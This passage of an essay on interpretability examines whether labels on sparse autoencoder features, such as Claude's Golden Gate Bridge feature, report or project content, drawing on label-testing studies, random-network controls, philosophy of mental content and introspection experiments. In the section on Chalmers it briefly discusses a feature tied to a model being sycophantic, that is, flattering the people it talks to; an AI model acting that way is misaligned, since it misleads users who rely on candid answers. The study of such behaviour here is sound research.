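The same figures also support labels, because 94% of the well-labelled features were active on more than half of the new passages. However, Tian and colleagues tested only about a fifth of the features they sampled. They left out features that were often inactive on shortened passages and features too rare to supply 15 examples in two million tokens, as one for the Golden Gate Bridge probably would be. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, and the bridge feature's dictionary is more than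 thirty times the size of the largest they tested.

### Labels that are too broad

The usual way of scoring labels barely penalizes broad wording. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score as the share of passages for which a judging model correctly predicts, from the label, whether the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active only on Labradors and its label is "dogs". The judging model is given 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones, one of which mentions a poodle. It gets only the poodle passage wrong, so the label scores 99%. If all 50 of the other passages were about poodles, the label would score 50%, no better than guessing.

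In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) test a feature's label by looking for sentences that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature, then checking whether the label wrongly covers them. They found that automatic explanations tend to be too broad and to fail to account for polysemanticity. Building each explanation from several components and revising it step by step improved its quality. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) developed an automated agent that writes several rival explanations for a feature, designs experiments to test them and revises them based on the results.

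Tian and colleagues found the same problem by accident. In early trials, they included automatic labels in the instructions for writing new passages, and the passages became less likely to activate the features. If adding a label makes new passages match the feature less well, the label has lost information that was in the examples.

These results mostly show labeling errors, and the revised labels are harder to dismiss as projection. An investigator who tries to refute a label with near misses and fails has evidence for it, because the results would probably have been different if the label were wrong.

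### Features for reasoning

Some researchers start with a concept and look for features that match it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, explain why this can give a different answer from starting with the feature. They treat a concept as a set of inputs. In their example, a search for units that cover all tigers finds units 1, 2 and 4. But starting with unit 4 and checking what activates it reveals both tigers and cars, so someone who had only searched for tigers might call it a tiger unit.

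Many studies of reasoning compare a model's activations on worked solutions with its activations on ordinary text, and label the features that differ most as reasoning features. The difference could also come from words such as "wait" and "let", which are common in worked solutions.

In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested such labels on six open models. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text, and inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, depending on the setting, but these figures include weak effects. In the main settings, between 23% and 66% showed a large effect.

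They then used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to try to refute the "reasoning" label for 248 features that the inserted words had not clearly affected. Gemini wrote text that sounded like reasoning but contained none, such as a complaint that begins "Okay, the biggest issue with this coffee machine is the noise", and paraphrased real reasoning in a different style. Text without reasoning counted as a false alarm if it activated the feature at more than half its maximum on the original reasoning samples, and a paraphrase counted as a miss if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 features passed as a reasoning feature.

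This standard is strict, and the search ran for up to ten rounds per feature. It would be useful to run the same search on an undisputed feature, such as the one for Arabic script, for comparison. But the inserted words alone show that many of these labels were projected. The original evidence was a difference between two kinds of text, which a feature that responds only to "wait" would also produce.

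Ma and colleagues also explain why sparse autoencoders may favour such cues. They imagine that the activations for reasoning have a fixed part, which is the cue, and a variable part of size *b* spread over *n* directions, because people can express the same reasoning in many ways. The sparsity penalty takes the same amount off every feature's activity, which removes the small ones completely. Even with an ideal dictionary, the share of the variable part that survives, measured by its squared size, is at most

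$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

where λ is the weight of the penalty. For example, let the cue and the variable part both have size 1, let *n* be 100 and let λ be 0.5. Each of the 100 directions then has a typical activity of about 0.1, and the penalty takes off 0.25. The cue keeps an activity of 0.75. For the variable part, *u* is 2.5, so at most 1.4% of it survives.

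Ma and colleagues offer this simplified model as motivation for their tests. They also point out that reasoning might be spread over many features, or mixed with cues in some of them. The study is evidence against labeling these individual features "reasoning", but it doesn't show that the language models lack internal states for reasoning.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

Labeling the features of a network that has learned nothing can show how much a good label score means. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia, a family of open models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They made versions with random weights, trained autoencoders on these and on the normal models, and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a label for each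 feature, then used the label to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage activated the feature.

In the larger models, labels for the random versions scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. The gap was clearer in the smaller models, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' result for a one-layer model. As a further control, the team replaced each token's input with new random numbers every time the token appeared, and label scores fell almost to chance.

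A random network can get good scores because it processes the same word in much the same way each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a direction for the word "file", and the label "the word 'file'" will be true. Heap and colleagues found that features of the random networks were usually active on one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers were less tied to particular tokens.

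Most of these labels therefore described well when the features were active, and they involved no projection. Taking a high average score as evidence that a network had learned the concepts in its labels would be projection, because networks that learned nothing get similar scores. Heap and colleagues do not rule out that autoencoders find more in trained models than in untrained ones.

Korznikov and colleagues tried the opposite control. They kept the trained model and made part of the dictionary random. In some versions they froze either the encoder's weights or the features' directions at random starting values. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move up to about 37 degrees from where it started. The scores were close to those of fully trained autoencoders:

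| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting activity from labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These figures make random dictionaries look better than they are. The soft-frozen version matched the trained autoencoder on editing facts, but the version with completely frozen directions scored between 0.57 and 0.62, and the version with a frozen encoder scored 0.63. A soft-frozen direction can also still learn a lot. In a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular target, but turning it 37 degrees towards the target can raise their cosine similarity to 0.6.

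The frozen encoder is the best control for labels, because the encoder determines when each feature is active. With it, only about 30% of features had labels that scored above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. Learning therefore matters a good deal for labels, though some random features score fairly well. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs".

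Better measures are possible. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained dictionaries for an image model with an untrained dictionary and with random activations. Measures of how well features matched concepts people had marked in the images clearly separated the trained dictionaries from both controls. On another measure, CKNNA, the untrained dictionary scored higher than the trained ones. But a measure based on human annotations can only detect matches to human concepts, so a feature that responded to something real that nobody had marked would score poorly.

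For language models, Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited the standard set of tests. It found that two were too unreliable to use and that the others gave noisier results than researchers had assumed.

### Choosing which features to show

Some features will pass even a strict test by luck if researchers test enough of them. If a feature without the right content had one chance in 100,000 of passing a test, about 120 of the 12 million live features in the bridge feature's dictionary would pass, enough to fill a paper with examples.

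The simplest control is to report results for a random sample of features. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* proposes a more formal control. The method removes each feature during a run to test whether the model needs it, and limits the expected share of false positives among the features that pass. If the limit is 5% and 100 features pass, the expected number of false positives is no more than about five.

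Selection probably doesn't explain the bridge feature, because luck in the choice of examples would not carry over to new tests such as photographs and steering. But readers cannot judge the other labels in the dictionary from this one feature.

### Whether networks learn human concepts by accident

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, object to the assumption behind all this labelling. They complain that many researchers in explainable AI take it for granted that networks learn human concepts just by being good at classifying pictures or completing sentences. On this assumption, all that remains is to find out which part stands for which concept. They give three reasons for doubt:

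- Some training methods, such as dropout, penalise a network for relying on individual neurons and so force it to spread information out.
- Units that are active along with a concept often don't play its role. Cutting out a bird classifier's "wing" neuron may barely change how it classifies birds with different wings.
- People share concepts partly because they need to communicate and to handle many different tasks. A network that only has to classify pictures can use shortcuts instead.

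Dropout is a problem for labels on single neurons, but not for labels on directions that combine many neurons, the kind an autoencoder is trained to find.

Freiesleben and König's complaint about causal roles was fair for the image networks they had in mind. Removing Claude's California feature showed that some features of language models do play a causal role, but most labelled features have never been tested this way.

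Their point about communication is weaker for language models, which learn from what people write to one another and must handle almost every subject people write about. If prediction rewards a model for drawing the distinctions that writers draw, as Beckmann and Queloz argue, a state that matches a human concept is unlikely to be an accident. Shortcuts are still possible, as the features that respond to "wait" show. They are most likely for a label such as "reasoning", where a few common words are good indicators of the whole category.

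The best evidence against pure projection comes from comparing features with neurons. If labellers could read a concept into anything, they should have done equally well with both, but in Bricken and colleagues' tests, features scored well above neurons. This was true both when labels were used to predict activity on new text and when a human judge rated samples blind. *Literature Review*, an online summary of Templeton and colleagues' paper, reports that features in Claude 3 Sonnet were also more consistent and specific than neurons.

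The features were mostly distinct from individual neurons. For 82% of the features that Templeton and colleagues sampled from their smallest dictionary, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. The online critic replies that even 0.3 is far more than chance would produce, so features and neurons are related. But when the team inspected the best-matching neurons for a random set of features, they found almost no resemblance in subject between the neurons and the features.

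The comparison with neurons shows that the labeller's imagination can't explain the high scores. But the scores may reflect only patterns in the text rather than what the model learned, because features of random networks can score well too.

Testing whether labels predict a feature's effects helps with this. Bricken and colleagues' labels were written only from passages that activate a feature, but they also predicted which next tokens the feature makes more likely, and did so better than labels for neurons. In a completely random network, the words that activate a direction have no sensible connection to the words it promotes, so labels should predict no better than chance. The connection between the bridge feature's inputs and outputs is therefore good evidence that its label picks out something Claude learned, whether that is the bridge, its name or text about it.

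## Whether interpretation partly makes the content

Asking whether a label reports a feature's content or projects it presupposes that the feature either has or lacks that content before anyone interprets it. Some philosophers reject or weaken this assumption. Donald Davidson and David Lewis held that a person has a belief if the best interpretation of the whole person ascribes it. Frances Egan holds that scientists can fully explain a mechanism without saying what its states are about, and that they add everyday content for their own purposes.

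### Interpreting Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what he would do in other circumstances. We have to work out what he believes, wants and means from these facts alone. Lewis asks "how do the facts determine these facts?", meaning how the physical facts determine the mental and linguistic ones, and isn't offering a practical method for discovering them.

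His answer is that the correct interpretation is the one that best satisfies six principles, which he takes from common sense:

- Charity: Karl believes and wants roughly what we would have believed and wanted with his evidence and training.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- Truthfulness: he tries to say things only when they are true, and expects the same of the people he talks to.
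- Generativity: a finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
- Manifestation: his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- Triangle: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Suppose Karl picks up an umbrella when the sky darkens. He might believe that it will rain and want to stay dry, or he might believe that umbrellas attract rain and want to get wet. Both interpretations give him a reason for picking it up, but the first fits Charity better because he has never had evidence that umbrellas attract rain.

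Davidson's interpreter can use only facts about behaviour, whereas Lewis's can also use facts about what happens inside Karl (Chalmers 2025, *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*). In *Interpretivism*, Byrne quotes Davidson's view that what a fully informed interpreter could know about a speaker's meanings and beliefs is "all there is to learn". Byrne doesn't count Lewis as holding this view, because Lewis's interpreter is only a vivid way of putting the problem. For Lewis, the physical facts and the principles settle what Karl believes, whether or not anyone interprets him.

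Interpretationism doesn't automatically let labellers give features their content. If the best interpretation of Claude 3 Sonnet makes the bridge feature about the bridge, then on Lewis's view it was about the bridge before May 2024, and the label reports this. Davidson, however, once argued that a child's word "table" refers to tables only because someone else responds to both tables and the child. Many people have talked with Claude, but they respond to its words and never see its features.

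### A state inside a system

Davidson's interpreter might conclude that Claude believes the bridge is in San Francisco, but would have no use for a label on a feature. Lewis's approach can also assign content to internal states. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) gives the example of a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. One of its hardware states counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this model. Lewis says that a defective calculator in that state still has that number in register 17, even though the state does something different in it. The scheme of interpretation that works best for the whole kind is "ipso facto correct" for each member.

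Golden Gate Claude resembles the defective calculator. Its bridge feature was equally active whatever the conversation was about, so someone who studied only that copy couldn't connect the feature with anything Claude read. On Lewis's view, the feature keeps whatever content the best scheme gives it in normal copies.

It is less clear which models belong to the same kind. Lewis concedes that if people's brains differ enough, Karl's kind might contain only Karl and the ways he might have been. Separately trained models can also differ greatly internally, so the relevant kind probably consists of copies of Claude 3 Sonnet rather than language models in general.

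Also unlike the bridge feature, which contributes only the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge," the calculator's state contributes a complete statement that can be true or false, "Register 17 contains 6099241494."

### Chalmers on propositions and sycophancy

Chalmers proposes that researchers do for AI systems what Lewis imagined doing for Karl. They would start from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its environment. They would then work out its propositional attitudes, meaning its beliefs, desires and other attitudes towards propositions such as "the Golden Gate Bridge is large". Chalmers calls this propositional interpretability. Its long-term goal is a "thought log" that records a system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen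 move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

Chalmers uses a broader category, "generalized propositional attitudes", to avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds. A thermostat can have these because it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, even if it has no beliefs or desires.

Sparse autoencoders could help to produce such a log, because they find features without researchers having to choose the concepts in advance. But a list of active features doesn't determine what the model is thinking. If features for "kill" and "humans" are active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if the list gave a complete proposition, the model might represent it as true or as a goal. Strong activity in the bridge feature doesn't show whether Claude represents the bridge as closed or is planning to recommend a visit.

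Chalmers suggests combining autoencoders with a method that Feng and colleagues developed in 2024. They trained probes to detect names and countries in short descriptions of a miniature world, and another to detect which name went with which country. Together, the probes could recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy".

Chalmers also argues that some features with sensible labels may not represent what the labels name. A feature labelled "sycophancy" is active when the model is being sycophantic. But people can flatter without thinking about flattery, or even without having the concept. The feature may therefore mark a property of the system without representing it, as a fast pulse marks nervousness in a speaker. It might still represent sycophancy, for example if the model has an explicit goal of being sycophantic, but the published results don't show this. Chalmers adds that other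 features might correspond to whole propositions, such as that some code is unsafe, or to attitudes, such as uncertainty.

Like the doorbell, a sycophancy unit of this kind would be a counterexample to step 3 of the argument from activation and steering. It would track the model's flattery and increase it without being about flattery, just as adrenaline rises with fear and makes the heart pound without being about fear.

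An experimenter could test this by giving the model an essay that criticizes flattery without flattering anyone. A feature that represents sycophancy should be active on the essay, while one that only marks the model's own sycophancy should stay inactive until the model flatters someone.

The case that the label reports content is stronger for the bridge feature, because Claude isn't a bridge. The feature might mark a readiness to write about the bridge. But while someone can be sycophantic without representing sycophancy, it is hard to see how Claude could write about the bridge in many contexts without some internal state that stands for the bridge, its name or text about it.

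### Egan's gloss

On Egan's view, the choice among those candidates depends partly on purpose. *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (Egan 2018) divides an explanation of a mental capacity into a "theory proper" and a gloss. The theory proper describes the mathematical function a mechanism computes, the structures and steps it uses, and the correlations between its states and things in its normal environment. The gloss describes some of those states as representing things. Egan thinks the theory proper is enough to explain why the mechanism succeeds or fails. The gloss connects that theory to the ability people wanted to explain, such as seeing where things are.

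For the bridge feature, the theory proper would include the weighted sum that determines its activity, its correlation with text about the bridge and photographs of it, and its effects on Claude's later layers. The claim that the feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge would be the gloss.

Egan doubts philosophers will settle what the frog's internal state represents without considering what someone wants to explain. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* (Egan, 2026), the answer may be "fly" in an account of the frog's place in its environment, "food" in an account of its survival, and "small dark moving thing" in an account of how the mechanism works. Likewise, someone explaining how Claude gives tourists good directions might say the feature represents the bridge, while someone explaining how a middle layer sorts passages might say it represents text about the bridge.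 They can agree on every measurement, and neither has to be wrong.

On this view, a state can be accurate or mistaken only relative to a gloss, so without one there is no fact about whether the feature's weak response to Alcatraz is an error.

A gloss still needs justification. Egan says that nobody could justify interpreting a system's states as stock prices unless the states tracked the market. A gloss can also guide research before the theory is complete. The vision scientist David Marr called a structure EDGE in anticipation of its role in processes he described later. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" guides research in a similar way, since researchers don't yet know in detail how Claude's later layers use the feature.

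Egan distinguishes this view from standard interpretationism. The content belongs to the gloss, but the vehicles are real and have the same causes and effects however anyone interprets them. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call realism about vehicles and pragmatism about content "uneasy bedfellows". Sparse autoencoders give one reason for unease, because a researcher's choice of dictionary size determines whether there is one San Francisco feature or eleven. The researcher's purposes may therefore influence the choice of both vehicle and content. But once someone has picked a direction, its effects on Claude don't depend on why they picked it.

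Another objection is that content is sometimes part of the explanation. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* argues that in some areas of cognitive science it belongs to the theory itself. The bridge feature need not be such a case. Its label predicted the effect of steering, but one can make much the same prediction without saying that the feature represents anything. One can say that amplifying the direction will make Claude write the kind of text that normally activates it. Egan can also mention the bridge in describing what those texts and the photographs have in common, because the theory proper includes correlations with things in the world.

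A reader of Egan's précis objected that calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" is already an interpretation. The same objection applies to "Claude's ability to answer questions about the bridge." Egan replied that theorists do use content to describe what they want to explain, but needn't use it in the explanation itself. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't explain how Claude's answers come to be about anything.

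### Putnam's rock

If interpretation settles content, something has to rule out absurd interpretations. Hilary Putnam argued that requiring only a mapping from a system's states to a program's states rules out almost none. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B. Over four minutes, a rock warming in the sun passes through four slightly different physical states, r1, r2, r3 and r4. If we let "A" mean "r1 or r3" and "B" mean "r2 or r4", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, so it counts as running the program. With more complicated definitions, we could map the rock's states onto much longer programs.

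Chalmers replied to such arguments in the 1990s by requiring the right causal structure. A system runs a program only if it has parts that correspond to the program's parts and affect one another in the same way. The rock just happened to pass through four states, and this doesn't show what it would have done from any other starting point. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the requirement precisely:

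$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here *L* is the physical system, *H* is the program, and *i* is an experimenter's change to the system. The function ω translates that change into a change to the program, and τ translates the system's states into the program's states. The equation requires that we get the same result whether we change the system, run it and translate the outcome, or translate the change, apply it to the program and run the program.

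One of their examples is a small network that receives four numbers. Two of its units compute max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁). Both are zero if the first two numbers match, and exactly one is positive if they differ. We can therefore interpret the pair of units as standing for whether the numbers match. Neither unit can stand for a match by itself, since either can be zero when the numbers differ. To test this interpretation, an experimenter could make the first two numbers different, set both units to zero and see whether the rest of the network behaves as if the numbers matched.

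Causal structure is not enough either. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, we can map any neural network onto any algorithm if the translation can be as complicated as we like. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A complicated enough translation can then recover the input from the activations and compute the algorithm itself.

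This also happens in practice. In one experiment, researchers mapped randomly initialised language models onto an algorithm for working out which of two people in a sentence received something. When they swapped activations between inputs, the outputs matched the algorithm's predictions 100% of the time, although the models had learned nothing. The problem doesn't arise if the mapping has to be simple, for example if it can only use weighted sums. As training progressed, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect match, which suggests that the match then partly reflected something the models had learned.

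But a simplicity rule that allows only weighted sums would miss any concepts with a more complicated arrangement. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to balance complexity against accuracy.

### Swapping the bridge for Alcatraz

Another of Putnam's arguments, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* covers in its discussion of Lewis, concerns reference rather than computation. Suppose we pair the Golden Gate Bridge with Alcatraz and every other thing with itself. We then reinterpret Claude's words so that "the Golden Gate Bridge" refers to Alcatraz and "is orange" applies to anything whose partner is orange. "The Golden Gate Bridge is orange" is still true, because Alcatraz's partner, the bridge, is orange. If we reinterpret every other word in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value.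 So even a complete list of Claude's true and false statements wouldn't show that its words refer to the bridge rather than Alcatraz.

An obvious reply is that text about the bridge and photographs of it activate the feature strongly, while text about Alcatraz and photographs of it do so only weakly. Putnam answered replies of this kind by saying that we could reinterpret the word "cause" too. But the requirement is that the bridge itself has the right connection to the feature, not that some sentence about causes is true. Lewis later added that interpretations are better when they assign more natural properties, and being orange is more natural than having an orange partner.

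These replies rule out the Alcatraz interpretation, but they don't settle whether the feature represents the bridge or text about it. Both are causally connected to the feature, and neither is contrived like "having an orange partner".

### Interpreting one feature alone

These arguments constrain interpretation by simplicity, causal structure and fit with behaviour. The bridge feature meets the simplicity constraint, because the encoder's calculation is simple. Steering provides some evidence about its causal structure. But for Davidson and Lewis, fit with behaviour means that a whole set of beliefs and desires makes sense of everything a person does. "Golden Gate Bridge" isn't a belief, so Charity can't favour it as a true one. It also can't give Claude a reason to do anything, as Rationalization requires.

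Looking at one state in isolation can also mislead. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". From the first two results alone, an interpreter might conclude that the model believed the tower was in Rome. An interpretation of the whole model would also have to account for the third, and might not include that belief.

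Claude may not be the kind of whole that Davidson and Lewis had in mind. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models' outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but the evidence inconclusive. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes that we talk to quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and that each one belongs to a conversation rather than to the model. If so, the same bridge feature plays a part in many quasi-agents, and a good interpretation of it would have to suit them all.

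Claude is easier to interpret than Karl in one respect, because researchers can replay its conversations. Byrne gives the example of a walker who notices a rabbit, shows no sign of it and soon forgets. Someone who knew only what the walker actually did could never find out that the walker believed there was a rabbit ahead. They would also need to know what the walker would have said to a rabbit hunter on the path, and nobody can replay the walk to learn that. If the bridge feature is active while Claude answers a question about something else, researchers can run the conversation again up to that point and ask Claude whether the text mentioned a bridge.

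The best approach is to interpret Claude as a whole and then ask what the feature contributes, much as a linguist works out a word's meaning from the sentences it appears in. But Lewis conceded that the truth conditions of whole sentences don't determine the meanings of their parts, at least without further constraints. A feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" is likewise a part of a whole, so its content could remain unsettled even if we knew everything Claude believed.

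### How a label could confer content

A label could give a feature its content if the person labelling it chooses among interpretations that fit the facts equally well. Suppose a car skids off an icy bend at high speed. A road engineer blames the ice, and a driving instructor blames the speed. Both factors were there before anyone investigated, and each person picks the one that matters for their work. Neither could correctly blame the phase of the moon, because it had no effect on the skid.

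If Egan is right, labelling a feature is similar. The feature's correlations and effects were there before May 2024, but nothing about the feature alone made it represent the bridge rather than text about the bridge. People choose between these interpretations for a particular purpose when they label the feature. Step 5 of the argument from activation and steering is then false, because the feature didn't already have the specific content that the label gives it. The label isn't projection either if its users claim only that it fits the facts and suits their purpose. They would be projecting if they insisted that the feature was really about the bridge and not about text, because the evidence would be the same either way.

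Interpreting a feature is more constrained than naming it. Researchers could name the feature "Tuesday" as a parent names a child, and the name couldn't be mistaken. But if they said that the feature represented Tuesday, they would be wrong, because its activity has no particular connection with Tuesdays. They would also have to withdraw the interpretation "Golden Gate Bridge" if new passages showed that the feature responded just as strongly to every suspension bridge.

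This kind of content also differs from the content a feature acquires when a company puts it to use. That content begins only with the use, but an interpretation can apply to the past, as when economists identify a recession in a century when nobody had the word. Someone who adopts the label today can say that the feature represented the bridge when Claude answered a tourist's question in April 2024, a month before the feature had a name.

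## Labels supplied by the model and words coined for its features

A labeller's purposes and vocabulary affect which label a feature gets, so some researchers have tried to do without a human labeller. They have asked models to name their own internal states and have coined new words to avoid choosing among existing ones.

### Asking Claude about an inserted concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models could notice a concept that a researcher had inserted. To get a direction for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added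 the direction to the model's activations from just before the question until the end of the answer.

A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept. Without that last condition, a model could succeed by talking about bread, for example, and then inferring from its own odd words that the thought had been injected.

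Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials where Lindsey inserted nothing, it never claimed to detect a thought. Inserting the same directions didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions that it normally answers no, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the successes.

Most trials failed. With "ocean" inserted, Claude denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths it behaved more like Golden Gate Claude, and with "vegetables" inserted it said that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

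### Noticing a change and naming it

When a model notices an injected concept and names it, the naming is less impressive than the noticing. Lindsey points out that steered models tend to talk about whatever they are steered towards. A model that has begun a sentence with "I am thinking about" may finish it with "love" just because steering has made that word more likely. The noticing is harder to explain, because it is not obvious why adding a direction for bread would make a model answer "yes, I detect an injected thought".

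Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, separated the ability to detect an injected thought from the ability to name it. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When incoherent answers are excluded, Qwen reported an injected thought on 53.9% of trials at its best layer, but it named the right concept on no more than 13.9% at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If Qwen had partial access to the injected concept, one would expect it to guess "cake" more often than "apple" when the concept was "bread".

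They also stopped the steering at the end of the question, before Qwen began to answer. Qwen noticed the insertion about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less often if the concept had been inserted in the later layers. That suggests the correct word came from continued steering. For layers 20 to 40, stopping early made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. Some trace of the concept evidently remained after the steering stopped, but this doesn't show that Qwen used the trace to recognise what had been inserted.

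Even a model's claim to have noticed an injected thought needs some caution. At one setting, steered Qwen reported 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported detecting an injected thought more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that it does detect something. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, finds that detection is strongest when a model responds as the assistant it was fine-tuned to be, and traces detection to a calculation, spread over many directions, that responds to anomalies.

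A correct answer of "bread" is therefore mostly another steering result. Lindsey built the direction from activations recorded when the model was about to talk about bread, so adding that direction should be expected to produce the word. The fact that the model detects the insertion does suggest that it has another internal state, one sensitive to the inserted state. But this other state seems to track that something is out of place, regardless of what it is.

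### A word that Claude did not choose

Another of Lindsey's experiments is better evidence, because the model doesn't have to name anything. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence unrelated to bread, asked what word came to mind, and wrote the answer "bread" on its behalf. When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude normally called it an accident. When Lindsey repeated the exchange but added the direction for "bread" while Claude was processing the sentence, Claude more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Adding the direction for a different word, as a control, did not have this effect.

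In this experiment, a later calculation compares an earlier state with a word and gives a different result when they match. Anomaly detection alone can't explain that, and neither can a push towards saying "bread", since the word was already on the page. The state seems to work as a record of what Claude was about to say. That supports a label, but the experiment would come out the same whether the right label was bread or "the word 'bread'".

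Claude's reports of concepts inserted into its activations lack a check that people's reports of pain have. Both can be seen as only a route from an internal state to a word. A child learns "headache" from adults who can't feel the child's pain, and nobody concludes that the adults projected the pain. But the adults can partly check the child's use of the word, because headaches tend to come with fevers, bumps and complaints about noise. Claude learned "bread" from people who used it for bread. Its training never included inserted concepts, and nothing corrected it when it applied the word to its own activations.

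Asking a model to label its own features changes who picks the label, but the model chooses from the same human vocabulary. If a direction in Claude matches no human concept, Claude can still only report it with an existing word.

### Training models to describe features

Researchers can supply the missing correction by training. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) took features from autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, inserted each feature's direction into a copy of the model, and trained the copy to produce the label listed on Neuronpedia. They then tested the copy on 1,550 features they had left out of training. A language model rated how closely each answer matched the existing label.

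| Source of the description | Agreement with existing labels (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, a close relative, trained | 77.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 70.3 |
| The label of the most similar feature in the training set | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40.1 |

The trained Llama did much better than a method that copied the nearest label, so it had learned something general about how directions relate to descriptions. It also did better than Qwen, a result Li and colleagues attribute to a model's privileged access to its own workings. The advantage was larger for whole activations, which had no existing labels to match. The trained Llama's descriptions predicted where a direction would be active with a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.21 for Qwen's.

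"Privileged access" may be too strong a term for this advantage, since Llama 3 8B described its relative's features just as well. A larger Llama model also did much better after Li and colleagues trained a conversion between the two models' activations. Much of the advantage may come from the explaining model using the same coordinates as the model it describes.

The source of the correct answers matters most for the question of projection. Those answers were Neuronpedia labels, which other language models had written in ordinary human words from passages that activated the features. A describer trained on these labels learns to label as those models did. If they called every feature for spies and passwords "secrecy", the describer will too, and a score of 100 would mean perfect agreement with them.

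Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, avoid using feature labels. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used questions with known answers, such as which tokens came before or after. But Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report that oracles tend to be vague and to make things up. They are also hard to evaluate, because an oracle might recover the original text from the activations and then answer from the text. If it recovers "we drove north from San Francisco across the strait" and answers that the model is thinking of the Golden Gate Bridge, the oracle may have made that inference itself. The same worry arose for the probes of Othello-GPT. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) quotes the developers of one oracle as admitting that it often answers "even when confidence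 is low".

### Descriptions that identify a state without being true of it

Natural language autoencoders score a description by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it, so they seem to need no correct description for comparison. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text, however, because they found that training was unstable without an initial stage.

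*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much the starting summaries matter, using Qwen2.5 7B. In one version, Claude made the summaries as accurate as it could. In another, it was told to write only falsehoods. After full training, the descriptions from the first version accounted for 70% of the variance in the activations, and those from the second for 68%. Yet 99.3% of the claims in the second version's descriptions were implausible given the text. Few of the first version's claims were plausible either, as the share fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

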